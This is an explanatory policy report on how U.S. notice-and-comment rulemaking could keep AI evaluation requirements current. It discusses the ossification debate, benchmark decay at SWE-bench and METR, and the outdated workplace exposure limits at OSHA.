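# Notice-and-comment rulemaking and the updating of AI evaluation standards

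## How notice-and-comment rulemaking works and which parts of an AI testing rule go out of date

Notice-and-comment rulemaking is the usual way U.S. federal agencies make binding regulations. An agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from anyone, and then publishes a final rule along with its reasons and its answers to the significant comments. Congress created the procedure in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, and it is now in section 553 of title 5 of the U.S. Code. Agencies publish more than 2,000 final regulations a year on average, most of them through this procedure, according to *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report by GAO, the auditing arm of Congress.

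An agency could use the same procedure to require developers to test their AI systems. These tests, called evaluations, are structured assessments of what a system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. The rule could fall behind because AI systems change within months, while a typical major rule takes more than a year to make and every amendment has to go through the procedure again. How much this matters depends on which part of the rule is out of date.

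### One rule from start to finish

An agency that wants to require developers to test AI models for dangerous abilities before release needs authority from Congress. Regulations generally start with an act of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Rulemaking Process* (2013). If no statute covering AI models gives the agency that authority, it has to wait for one, possibly indefinitely.

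Once an agency has the authority to make a rule, its staff draft the text. If they expect the rule to affect the economy by $100 million or more, they must also analyze its costs and benefits. Section 553 sets no time limit for this work.

The draft then goes to the White House. Under President Clinton's 1993 executive order, most agencies submit their "significant" rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a unit of the president's budget office. OIRA checks the cost-benefit analysis, asks other agencies for their views, and makes sure the rule fits the president's policies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). OIRA reviews a significant rule twice, first as a proposal and then in final form. Review times vary widely. OIRA cleared one Transportation Department rule in March 2026 after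 28 days, based on the dates in Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves DOT Rulemaking Procedure Final Rule* (2026). A workplace safety rule on electrical protective equipment was under review for more than 500 days, according to The Regulatory Review's *Predicting Regulatory Delay*.

After clearance, the agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice must cite the legal authority for the rule, explain how the public can take part, and either give the rule's terms or describe the issues. Since 2023 it has also had to link to a plain-language summary of no more than 100 words.

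The statute then requires the agency to take public comments. It sets no minimum period, but agencies typically allow at least 30 days. Staff then read the comments, decide what to change, and write their answers, which takes most of the time. The Transportation Department published the proposal for its 2026 rule on May 16, 2025, and sent the final version to OIRA 284 days later, on February 24, 2026. That rule concerned the department's own procedures and largely revived provisions it had rescinded in 2021. A rule on a new technical subject would presumably take at least as much work.

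The agency publishes the final rule in the Federal Register with its responses to comments and what the statute calls a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. The wait between White House clearance and publication can add to the delay. The Regulatory Review put the average wait at 16.9 days, and at close to 46 days for the Environmental Protection Agency. The electrical equipment rule waited 111 days at this stage.

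Section 553 generally requires a delay of at least 30 days between a rule's publication and its effective date. For a major rule, a category that roughly matches the $100 million test, the Congressional Review Act makes the delay 60 days, counted from publication or from the day Congress receives the rule, whichever is later. Congress can use a fast-track procedure to overturn a rule by joint resolution.

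Anyone the rule harms can then challenge it in court. Judges may strike it down if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its authority, violated a constitutional right, or skipped a required procedure. Litigation has no set length. An agency that expects a lawsuit has reason to answer comments carefully earlier in the process.

The law fixes only the short waits, while the long ones depend on the agency, the White House and the subject. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median of 401 days for major rules, from first listing on the government's regulatory agenda to final publication, though scholars disagree about what to conclude from such figures. An agency may skip the proposal and the comments when it finds good cause, as in an emergency. Otherwise it must follow the procedure whenever it creates, amends or repeals a rule, and replacing one named test with another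 is an amendment.

### Rules, guidance and standards

Agencies can act more quickly by issuing guidance, which covers statements of policy and interpretations of existing law. Guidance needs no notice and comment, so an agency can rewrite it as soon as its own officials agree. However, guidance does not bind the public, while a valid rule does so "to the same extent as a congressional statute", in the words of a 1987 appeals court decision that the Congressional Research Service quotes. Ignoring guidance on testing may be unwise for a developer, but it does not break the law as ignoring a rule would.

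A consensus standard comes from outside the agency. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) adopts the definition used by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency: an agreed way to carry out a technical process, which experts develop and a recognized professional organization typically approves and publishes. The standard is voluntary until a law, rule or contract requires it. An agency can give it legal force by citing it in a regulation.

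Most AI evaluations are not standards in this sense. Abdu and Jacobs argue that companies and officials give evaluations unearned authority by describing them in the language of standards, since no comparable process of agreement produced them. The companies that sell AI systems also write many of the tests. Even if this critique is only partly right, it matters to a regulator, because a standards body usually has members and a procedure for revision, while a benchmark (a fixed set of problems with a scoring method) may have only an author, who can abandon it in a blog post.

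### Four layers of a testing rule

A hypothetical one-sentence rule might require any developer who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to test the model before release, using a named set of problems, to see whether it can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. This rule contains four decisions. It imposes a duty to test, lists the dangers to test for (biological weapons and network intrusion), fixes a test method (the named set of problems), and sets a coverage threshold (the amount of computing that determines which developers must comply).

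These layers can go out of date separately, so a government can change which systems a testing policy covers without changing the duty to test. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) compares two White House memoranda on how federal agencies use AI. The Biden administration's memorandum of March 2024 applied to "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" systems. The Trump administration's replacement of April 2025 dropped both categories in favor of a single one, "high-impact AI". Both memoranda directed agencies to test systems before deployment under realistic conditions, assess their impact, and monitor them afterwards. Politics caused the change in coverage, not technical progress, and the White House could make it without notice and comment because the memoranda were directives to agencies.

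The list of dangers rests on evidence about the models that existed when the evidence was gathered. Ho and colleagues cite a 2023 exercise by the research organization RAND, in which plans for a biological attack made with help from language models were no more viable than plans made with the internet alone. A regulator who relied on that result in 2023 might reasonably have left biological weapons off the list. But someone would have needed to repeat the exercise as models improved, because the result applied to the models of 2023. A list can also go out of date if it makes developers keep testing for a danger that has turned out to be minor.

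### Tests that wore out

Of the four layers, the test method is the one whose aging is best documented. Ho and colleagues list several reasons why benchmarks fail. Test material may appear in a model's training data, which inflates its score. Benchmarks may also become saturated, meaning that models score so close to perfect that the benchmark no longer separates a good model from a better one.

SWE-bench Verified shows how a careful test can fail within two years. OpenAI released its 500 programming problems in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 candidates from an older benchmark and discarded the faulty ones. Each problem comes from a real bug in a public software project. The model receives a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes hidden checks. Developers widely reported their models' scores, and OpenAI used progress on such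 tasks in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks.

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The company had audited 138 problems that one of its models did not consistently solve, and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or a sixth of the full set). In one, the hidden checks required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a working repair that used any other name would fail. OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined had seen parts of the test, since each could reproduce the original human repair, or specific wording from the problem, for some tasks.

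The two faults distort scores in opposite directions. Checks that reject correct answers make a model look weaker than it is, so a developer could report that a dangerous ability is absent when it is present. Memorized answers make a model look stronger than it is, which would cause a false alarm on a test of dangerous abilities and make safeguards look more reliable than they are on a test of safeguards.

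The replacement OpenAI recommended, SWE-bench Pro, fared worse. The best scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that test too. Automated review flagged 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and software engineers, with five reviewing each suspect task, put the share at 34.1%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. OpenAI sells coding models and has an interest in which tests people trust, but the account describes the audit's method in some detail and reverses the company's own advice.

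The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates OpenAI's withdrawal of its SWE-bench Pro recommendation to July 8, 2026, 135 days after the recommendation. If an agency had put a rule naming the test on its agenda the day OpenAI endorsed it, then at the median pace it would have published the final rule at the end of March 2027, almost nine months after the withdrawal. Commenters might well have warned the agency in time, but they could not easily have told it what to use instead, since OpenAI named no successor and asked others to build one.

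METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, has had trouble with saturation. It introduced its main suite of software tasks in March 2025 and enlarged it in January 2026, but the larger suite still had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do, as METR acknowledges in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the suite was nearly saturated by March 2026. METR added harder tasks in November. The two revisions came about ten months apart, and METR did not have to answer public comments or clear a White House review before making them.

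A saturated test can still be useful to a regulator. A company tracking progress wants to know which of two strong models is better, but a regulator applying a rule may only need to know whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a test that every new model passes can still show that. Faulty checks and leaked answers are more serious problems because they make even that result unreliable.

### What 401 days means at the current pace

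METR's main measure, the time horizon, gives a rough idea of how far AI abilities move while an agency works on a rule. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, runs an AI model on the same tasks, and finds the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The horizon measures task difficulty, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that it is not the length of time a model can work alone.

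Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found time horizons on largely software tasks doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. A rule that takes 401 days therefore spans about 3.7 doublings:

401 ÷ 110 ≈ 3.7, and 2^3.7 ≈ 12 to 13

If the best model could handle one-hour tasks when the agency listed its rule, the best model when the rule was published would handle tasks of twelve or thirteen hours. A major rule takes effect 60 days after that, when the best model would handle tasks of about 18 hours.

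ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If the 3.6-month doubling time were off by 10%, the change over 401 days would be somewhere between tenfold and seventeenfold. The choice of tasks makes a larger difference. In January 2026, METR estimated the doubling time since 2023 at 165 days with its older task suite and 131 days with the newer one, which imply about a fivefold and an eightfold change over the same 401 days. The horizons of individual models are even less certain. When Cotra wrote in March, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a recent model from the AI company Anthropic, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

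A twelvefold longer time horizon also doesn't mean that a model is twelve times better. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

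More important for rulemaking, the calculation measures change in ability, and test methods do not go out of date at the same rate. How long a test lasts depends partly on how far its hardest tasks exceed what models can already do. If the hardest tasks take a person 16 hours and the best models can handle tasks that take a person one hour, models will reach the hardest tasks after four doublings, which at 3.6 months each takes a little over 14 months. That is barely longer than the median rule takes to complete. A test with harder tasks would last longer, if someone could write and check them. But SWE-bench Pro failed because of faulty tasks, and adding harder ones would not have fixed that.

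More capable AI models do not automatically lead to better tests. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its researchers judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models already help find faults in existing tests, as they did in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro. Whoever maintains the test method in a rule can therefore expect some help from models in repairing it, but for now has to rely on people to design new tests.

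The doublings in time horizon are even less directly relevant to the rest of the rule. A duty to test before release needs no update when models go from handling one-hour tasks to twelve-hour ones. The list of dangers needs a new entry when models gain a particular harmful ability, which may happen early or late in a general trend based mostly on software work. A threshold in computing operations goes out of date when developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing, a change that time horizons do not measure.

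## How long rulemaking takes: the ossification debate

The 401-day median for major rules comes from a debate among legal scholars that began around 1990. One side argues that courts, presidents and Congress have placed so many demands on rulemaking that agencies take far too long to make rules, or stop trying. The other side has counted rules and measured how long they took, and mostly finds that agencies still finish many of them in under two years. A rule that names a particular AI test will need to be amended repeatedly, and the two sides' positions imply very different estimates of how often an agency would manage to do so.

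### The thesis of the 1990s

E. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), called rulemaking "ossified" at a Duke Law School conference in 1990. The word caught on after McGarity (1992), a law professor at the University of Texas, argued in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* that extra procedures, analyses and outside reviews had removed much of rulemaking's advantage over making policy case by case. As a result, McGarity wrote, agencies fail to regulate, take too long, abandon rules they have proposed, or make policy by improper routes, such as guidance that they treat as binding.

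Proponents of the thesis blame the courts most. In the early 1970s the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which hears many challenges to regulations, began to ask agencies for much more than the "concise general statement" that the statute requires. Under this approach, called hard-look review, an agency must explain its decision in detail, justify departures from past policy and consider alternatives. If the explanation falls short, the court can strike the rule down or remand it (send it back to the agency). An agency can't know in advance which objection will persuade a judge, so it tries to answer all of them. *Justice Denied* (McGarity 2013), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, describes how, for this reason, well-funded opponents hire consultants and lawyers to attack every detail of a rule's technical basis.

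The White House and Congress have smaller roles in the account. Presidents since Nixon have had their budget office review rules, and since Carter they have required cost-benefit analyses of the largest ones. McGarity reported in 1992 that one analysis could cost more than $2 million and take a year or more of staff time. Congress has also required agencies to analyze separately a rule's effects on small businesses, paperwork and the environment.

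Richard Pierce, a law professor at George Washington University, argued in 1995 that an agency will not make many rules if it expects each one to take five to ten years and tens of thousands of staff hours, and then to have a 50% chance of surviving in court.

The best-known case study is of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets safety standards for cars. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, who wrote its history in a 1987 article and the 1990 book *The Struggle for Auto Safety*, found that the agency had retreated from writing standards for new cars and come to rely almost entirely on recalling defective ones. It had lost six of twelve court cases over its rules but only one over a recall. McGarity testified in 2013 that the agency had effectively given up on making rules except where a statute required them.

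*State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court decision that lawyers usually read as endorsing hard-look review, also involved this agency. The agency had repealed a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts, and the Court found its reasons inadequate. An agency that drops or replaces a requirement therefore faces the same kind of review as one that creates it. The agency's retreat to recalls also had a drawback that would apply to AI, because a recall deals with a defect in a product already on sale, while a testing rule is supposed to find the problem before release.

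### Counting the rules

Case studies like this one can't show what happens to a typical rule. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, noted in *In Search of Slowness* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) that scholars had not chosen their cases at random, and that a single slow rule isn't enough to tell whether White House review delayed it or the agency was unsure what to do.

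Jason Yackee and Susan Yackee of the University of Wisconsin tried to settle the debate with statistics in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010). Using data on all active rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006, they measured the time from proposal to final rule and asked whether rules took longer if they went through White House review or needed a small-business analysis. They controlled for deadlines, agency budgets and other influences. Coglianese, who counts 14,495 rules in the analysis and dates them from 1988, reports that most finished well within two years.

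Surprisingly, the extra procedures were associated with faster rules. White House review was associated with a shorter wait for rules that finished within about 21 months, which was the great majority, and a longer wait only for the few that took longer. The Yackees suspected that agencies pay more attention to rules the White House will see. If so, review is partly a marker of priority, and the result doesn't show that adding a review would speed up a neglected rule. The finding about slower rules also leaves some room for the older view, since review may further delay a rule already held up for other reasons.

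In their next study, *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), Yackee and Yackee looked for a change over time in a single department, Interior, whose agencies manage public lands, national parks, wildlife and relations with Native American tribes. They chose Interior because its main agencies had existed since 1950, whereas the EPA and the workplace safety agency date only from 1970. They matched 2,792 proposals from 1950 to 1990 with the final rules that followed, and used the end of 1975 as the dividing line because the literature dated ossification from the mid-1970s.

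The department's proposed rules rose from about 72 a year between 1955 and 1975 to 111 a year between 1976 and 1990, and the share that became final barely changed, from nearly 89% to nearly 88%. The Yackees also counted press releases, secretarial orders, legal opinions and regulations issued without comment, and found no sign that the department had shifted to informal policymaking.

However, the Fish and Wildlife Service accounts for about four-fifths of the increase in volume, going from 18 proposals a year to 50. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 had given it the job of deciding which species to protect. A new statute that calls for many separate decisions will produce many rules even if each one has become harder to make.

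The Yackees did find that rulemaking slowed after 1976. Before then, the department finished about 80% of its successful proposals within 200 days and about 90% within a year. Afterward it finished about 40% within 200 days and 65% within a year, and took roughly two years to reach 90%. Still, only 17 rules in the dataset took five years or more. The Yackees also point out that the faster rules came with less explanation. The average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words in the early period to 4,014 in the later one, and the early rules often dealt with public comments in a sentence. Whether the slower process is too slow depends on the value of the longer explanations, which the data don't measure.

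Johnson (2008), in *Ossification's Demise?*, found much the same speed at the EPA, whose rules are more technical and more contested. The rules Johnson studied, from 2001 to 2005, generally became final 1.5 to 2 years after the proposal, although academics often gave three to five years as the norm. White House review made little difference to timing after the proposal stage. The EPA even finished its "economically significant" rules, roughly the same group as major rules, faster than the other rules on its agenda.

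Opponents challenged 75% of those economically significant rules in court. Johnson adds that Coglianese, counting differently, found challenges to 26% of all EPA rules and 35% of significant ones. Johnson also reports that most studies find that courts invalidate 30% to 40% of the rules they review. If that range holds for the most important EPA rules, courts invalidate roughly a quarter of them (0.75 × 0.3 to 0.4 gives 22% to 30%). The estimate is rough, because the studies of invalidation cover other rules and fewer than 1% of the EPA's rules were economically significant. It is well below Pierce's 50%, but still high enough to worry an agency that has spent years on a rule.

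### Where the 401 days come from

These studies measure time from when the agency publishes a proposal. The Cato Institute figure, from the think tank's magazine *Regulation*, is measured from an earlier point, when a rule first appears on the government's twice-yearly regulatory agenda. It covers 361 major rules that 71 agencies and sub-agencies issued from 2005 to 2014, and excludes any time in court.

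Completion times varied widely around the median. Agencies finished 46% of the rules in under a year, while 11% took more than five years, including six rules (1.7%) that took more than ten. In the Yackees' Interior data, fewer than 1% of rules took five years or more. The two studies measure from different starting points, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that very long delays are much more common among major rules.

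How long a rule takes depends as much on the agency as on the procedure. The office that runs Medicare and Medicaid typically took just over a year. Many of its major rules update payment rates, which it does through notice and comment on a fixed yearly schedule. The EPA's air office typically took two and a half years, and the workplace safety agency averaged a decade on the four rules it issued. If a rule took as long as the air office's typically did, the time horizons of AI models would double about eight times before it was finished.

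The 401-day figure is also slightly too low as an estimate for ordinary notice and comment. It includes 22 rules that agencies issued without a proposal and before listing them on the agenda, and without those the median is 440 days. An agency may also work on a rule for months or years before listing it, though sometimes it lists a rule on which it has done little. The magazine article concludes that the process has too few barriers, which fits Cato's general opposition to regulation, but its figures don't depend on that conclusion.

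Political will can speed up rulemaking. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank financial reform and the Affordable Care Act in 2010, and by the end of 2012 the Obama administration had issued 61 major final rules under the two laws. An AI testing rule that had the president's support could presumably move as fast, but its amendments would have to compete for attention under later presidents, who may care less about it.

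### How much damage courts do

Pierce and McGarity both treat judicial review as the main cause of delay, so it matters what happens to a rule after it loses in court. Jordan (2000), in *Ossification Revisited*, traced what happened to the rules that the D.C. appeals court sent back to agencies from 1985 to 1995. According to the Yackees' summary, agencies recovered their policies at least in part after all but five of 61 remands (Coglianese gives 71 cases). They usually did so fairly quickly by explaining the rule again.

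Patricia Wald, a judge on that court, gave similar testimony. According to Wald, the court sent back 22% of challenged agency decisions, compared with the 60% that Pierce had suggested. She thought that fixing them might take little more than a better explanation. If that is typical, a court defeat often delays a policy but seldom ends it.

But Jordan's method covers only rules that agencies finished and defended, so it misses ideas they dropped for fear of a lawsuit. Jordan accepts that judicial review may discourage agencies from attempting complex rules. Delay also matters when a rule names a technical test, because if the agency takes another year to explain and recover the rule, the test is a year older. Meanwhile, a developer might face the previous test or no test at all, depending on whether the court left the rule in force.

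### Pierce's reply

Pierce (2012) answered the Interior study in the same journal issue. In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, he praises the data but argues that none of it counts against the ossification thesis.

Pierce's first complaint is that the Yackees start timing a rule only when the agency proposes it. An agency does much of its work before then, partly because courts reject final rules that the proposal did not foreshadow. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters 2011), which Pierce cites, studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution and found that the agency spent an average of about four years on a rule before proposing it and a year and a half afterward. Pierce applies that ratio to the Interior Department and concludes that rules the Yackees timed at two years really took six to eight.

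That last step is weak, because standards for toxic emissions need years of engineering and health data, and there is no reason to think that a rule about park signs spends the same share of its time before the proposal. The general point still holds, though. Johnson says that White House review probably lengthens the work before a proposal, which that study did not measure. Yackee and Yackee concede that ossification may be worse than their figures suggest if agencies now spend longer on drafting.

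Pierce also objects that the Yackees mixed trivial rules with important ones. Pierce accepts that agencies can issue uncontroversial rules quickly and cheaply, and says the ossification thesis applies only to high-stakes controversies, roughly the hundred or so economically significant rules a year. McGarity later narrowed the claim further, telling the Senate that the process works reasonably well even for many major rules but fails for "high stakes" rules, such as those that start a new regulatory program, greatly expand an old one, or set an expensive precedent.

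These concessions make the thesis more plausible but harder to test. If scholars judge which rules were high-stakes by how hard companies fought them, high-stakes rules will be slow almost by definition. Pierce acknowledges that nobody had done a systematic study of economically significant rules large enough to give reliable results. The later Cato figures partly fill this gap. They show that a typical major rule takes a moderate amount of time and a sizable minority take many years, which both sides could accept.

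The third complaint is about the choice of periods. Pierce says the years before 1975 are a poor baseline because courts had made rulemaking difficult well before then, and Supreme Court decisions in 1973 and 1978 removed some of the obstacles. Pierce would instead compare rules from before and after 1906, when Congress first subjected an agency to both mandatory procedures and court review. In the 1850s, for example, a federal board subject to neither cut steamboat explosions by 80% within five years. This is an odd benchmark, since a modern agency would not be allowed to issue rules that nobody could challenge. Pierce's chronology also fits poorly with the Interior Department's record, since the department's rules slowed markedly in the years after courts had supposedly lost some of their power to delay them.

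The last complaint is about what counts as too slow. The Yackees took their standard from McGarity, who had written that the Federal Trade Commission once needed one to two years for a rule. Pierce prefers the deadlines that Congress writes into statutes. Agencies do badly by that standard, since one study found that the EPA had met only 17% of 328 Clean Air Act deadlines. The Yackees reply that some deadlines are impossible to meet from the start. McGarity also suggested to them in conversation that rulemaking is worse than it should be, even if it has not become worse over time. They answered that this claim may not be testable.

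### Which reading matters for updating a test

An agency writing the first federal rule on AI testing would be starting a new program over objections from some of the richest companies in the world. Even the skeptics' data include waits of five years or more for rules of this kind, and McGarity's version of the ossification thesis looks strongest for them.

Updating a rule to replace one named test with another could be routine if companies regard the new test as fairer or cheaper, but it could reopen the whole dispute if several models on the market would fail the new test. The Fish and Wildlife Service provides a rough comparison. From 1974 to 1990, it finished nearly all of its ordinary rules within a year of proposing them. For decisions under the Endangered Species Act, which depend on scientific evidence and often threaten someone's business, it finished slightly less than 60% within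 a year and about 85% within two. An update to an AI test would probably resemble the Endangered Species Act decisions, because commenters would dispute what the test measures and whether its answers had leaked.

Even two years may be optimistic, since that figure leaves out the time an agency spends choosing a replacement and writing its proposal. None of these figures covers the worse possibility that the agency never starts. McGarity argues that once an agency has been through the expense and turmoil of writing a rule, it has every incentive to leave it alone. The best evidence is the EPA's national air quality standards. Congress requires the agency to reexamine them every five years, but it has rarely finished on time without a lawsuit to force it. When it does finish, the next review is already well under way. The same reluctance discourages agencies from trying temporary or experimental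 rules, which would suit a field where tests quickly stop being useful.

*Dynamic Rulemaking* recounts that every president since Carter has ordered agencies to review their existing rules, largely because regulated industries asked for it. Reviews that start from industry complaints are a reasonable way to find rules that cost too much, but they are less likely to find tests that have become too easy, because a company that passes such a test has little reason to complain.

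Still, agencies do revise rules under outside pressure. Wagner and colleagues found that the EPA kept changing many of its toxic-air rules for years after publication, in response to petitions and lawsuits. The Yackees found in 2010 that deadlines help too, but a Fish and Wildlife Service employee told them that the agency gives absolute priority to deadlines set by courts and can often miss those set by Congress without much consequence. A statute that requires an AI regulator to review its tests every year may therefore achieve little unless somebody has the right to sue when the regulator misses the deadline.

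The average speed of rulemaking is therefore the less useful half of the debate for a technical test. The studies give good reason to think that an agency determined to update a test could often do so in one to three years, including some preparation. They give much less reason to think that the agency would keep updating it. Even one to three years is slow for a benchmark that may last eight months.

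### What has changed since 2024

Most of this evidence comes from a period when courts deferred to agencies on the meaning of statutes. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright* (2024), when it overruled the 40-year-old *Chevron* doctrine. In *New Challenges for Federal Regulations*, Revesz (2025) collects some of the alarmed reactions from law professors, including Laurence Tribe's remark that the Court had "essentially deconstructed the administrative state." Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though Congress can still expressly leave a choice to the agency.

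The decision weakens one of the skeptics' arguments. When the Yackees interviewed eleven Interior Department regulators in 2010, none regarded guidance as a substitute for a rule, largely because *Chevron* protected rules in court but not guidance. Without that protection, agencies gain less from the extra work of notice and comment, and may find guidance more attractive.

For AI testing, *Loper Bright* matters most when an agency first claims authority. An agency that extended an old consumer-protection or export statute to AI models would have to persuade a judge that the statute covers them. If Congress passed a law telling an agency to choose the tests, replacing one test with another later would raise few questions about the statute's meaning. The agency would still have to justify its technical reasoning under the older arbitrary-and-capricious standard, which *Loper Bright* did not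 change.

The White House has hindered new rulemaking more directly. An executive order that President Trump signed on January 31, 2025 requires agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose or issue a new one. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favors stronger regulation, had objected to the 2017 version, which required two repeals for each new rule. It argued that repealing a rule takes the same procedure as making one, so each rulemaking became three. By the same count, the new order turns each rulemaking into eleven, though an agency can reduce the number by repealing several rules at once. An amendment that raised the cost of AI testing could well count as a new regulation, giving the agency another reason to keep the old test.

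Repealing rules has meanwhile become easier, at least on paper. In *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions*, a memo from late 2025, the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) borrowed the scholars' term and blamed ossification for slowing the administration's agenda. McGarity and Pierce had complained that agencies could not protect the public fast enough, but the memo speeds up only actions that remove or lighten regulations, according to The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (2025). White House reviewers now have 28 or 14 days for such actions, depending on complexity, according to the National Law Review. The memo also directs agencies to use the good-cause exception to skip notice and comment when they repeal rules that are unlawful on their face.

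Susan Dudley, who ran White House regulatory review under George W. Bush, objected in The Regulatory Review's *DOGE Is Dead, But Deregulation Is Just Getting Started* (2025) that the memo puts speed ahead of durability. A repeal without comments or analysis is easier to challenge in court. It may still achieve its aim, since many of these shortcuts take effect before a judge can rule on them, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) points out. So far agencies seem to have used the fast route less than the White House hoped. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The deregulation machine hits bureaucratic resistance*, which welcomes deregulation, reported that new rulemaking had frozen in 2025 but that sweeping instant repeals had not happened. The biggest rollbacks had come from Congress, which overturned 16 Biden-era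 rules by resolution.

Under these policies an agency could drop an outdated AI test much faster than it could replace it with a harder one. In the meantime, companies would not have to pass either test.

AI might shorten some of the work. Interior Department regulators told the Yackees that they needed software to sort form letters from real arguments. The proposal to protect the polar bear had drawn more than 600,000 comments, only a small share of them substantive. Language models can do that job well, and agencies have begun to use them for more than sorting. Press reports in July 2025 described a tool the Department of Government Efficiency had built to pick out regulations for repeal, and in January 2026 reporters learned that the Transportation Department planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini.

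The legal risk comes from the same court decisions that slowed rulemaking. If a model mistakes a serious technical objection for a form letter, or drafts a justification that cites a study for something it doesn't show, a court can send the whole rule back. Officials can avoid this by checking the output carefully, but that uses up some of the time they saved. White House review and the comment period take as long as before. Companies that oppose a rule have language models too, so the detailed attacks that McGarity described, which used to require a team of consultants, have become much cheaper to produce.

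## Workplace exposure limits at OSHA: a list from 1971

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, averaged a decade per major rule in the Cato Institute's figures. It sets permissible exposure limits, the maximum amounts of particular chemicals that employers may allow in workplace air. Most of these limits date from 1971. OSHA has known for decades that many of them are too weak, and a court struck down its one attempt to replace them in bulk.

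### A two-year exemption

Section 6(a) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gave the new agency two years to adopt existing federal standards and national consensus standards without notice, comments or a hearing. OSHA used this power in 1971 to issue about 425 exposure limits, according to *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA*, a 1992 appeals court decision published on Justia. About 400 of the limits came from a 1968 list by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private body of specialists from government and universities. The Labor Department had already applied that list to federal contractors.

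ACGIH updates its list every year, but OSHA's copy stays the same until OSHA amends it. Congress wanted the standards "constantly improved and replaced as new knowledge and techniques are developed", in the words of a Senate report, but the act set no schedule for reviewing them. OSHA acknowledged in *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014) that its limits mostly reflect the immediate effects of chemicals and leave out newer research on long-term harm at lower exposures. It had limits for about 470 substances, while companies were reporting more than 7,600 chemicals made or imported in large quantities. David Michaels, then head of OSHA, called the limits "dangerously out of date" in 2015, when 95% of them had not changed since 1971, according to ISHN's *OSHA* (2015).

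OSHA also based hundreds of other requirements on about 200 consensus standards, and most of those requirements have not changed either. An employer who follows the current edition of a standard may therefore violate OSHA's rule, as GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) points out. Some employers may keep older equipment to avoid a citation.

### 428 substances in one rule

Once the two years were over, OSHA had to propose each new limit, take comments, and hold a public hearing if anyone asked for one. By 1988 it had issued only 24 rules for individual substances. At that rate, the 376 new or stricter limits it wanted would have taken more than 260 years.

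OSHA decided to issue the new limits all at once. It chose substances for which ACGIH's latest list had a stricter limit than OSHA's, or had a limit where OSHA had none. It published the proposal on June 7, 1988, took comments for 47 days, held a 13-day hearing, and accepted further evidence until October. The final rule came out on January 19, 1989, lowering 212 limits and adding 164. OSHA had discussed more than 2,000 studies and surveyed 5,700 firms, and it estimated that the rule would prevent 683 deaths a year.

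Industry and labor mostly supported the update. But some industry groups argued that the evidence was too thin, and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, argued that the method made the limits too weak. The challengers disputed only 23 of the 428 limits OSHA had considered, but in July 1992 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Atlanta, vacated the whole rule.

### What OSHA had to prove for each substance

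The judges had little objection to the procedure. They held that OSHA could combine many substances in one rule, that commenters had enough time, and that the ACGIH list was a reasonable way to choose the substances. They deferred to OSHA on the first point under *Chevron*, which courts can no longer do. But they also held that OSHA had to support each limit with evidence specific to that substance.

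This requirement comes from the Supreme Court's 1980 *Benzene* decision. OSHA had cut the limit for benzene from 10 parts per million to 1 because benzene causes leukemia and nobody had shown a safe level. The Court struck down the new limit because OSHA had not first shown that workers faced a "significant risk" under the old one. As an illustration, the lead opinion suggested that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death significant. OSHA has since treated one extra death per 1,000 workers, over a 45-year working life, as clearly significant.

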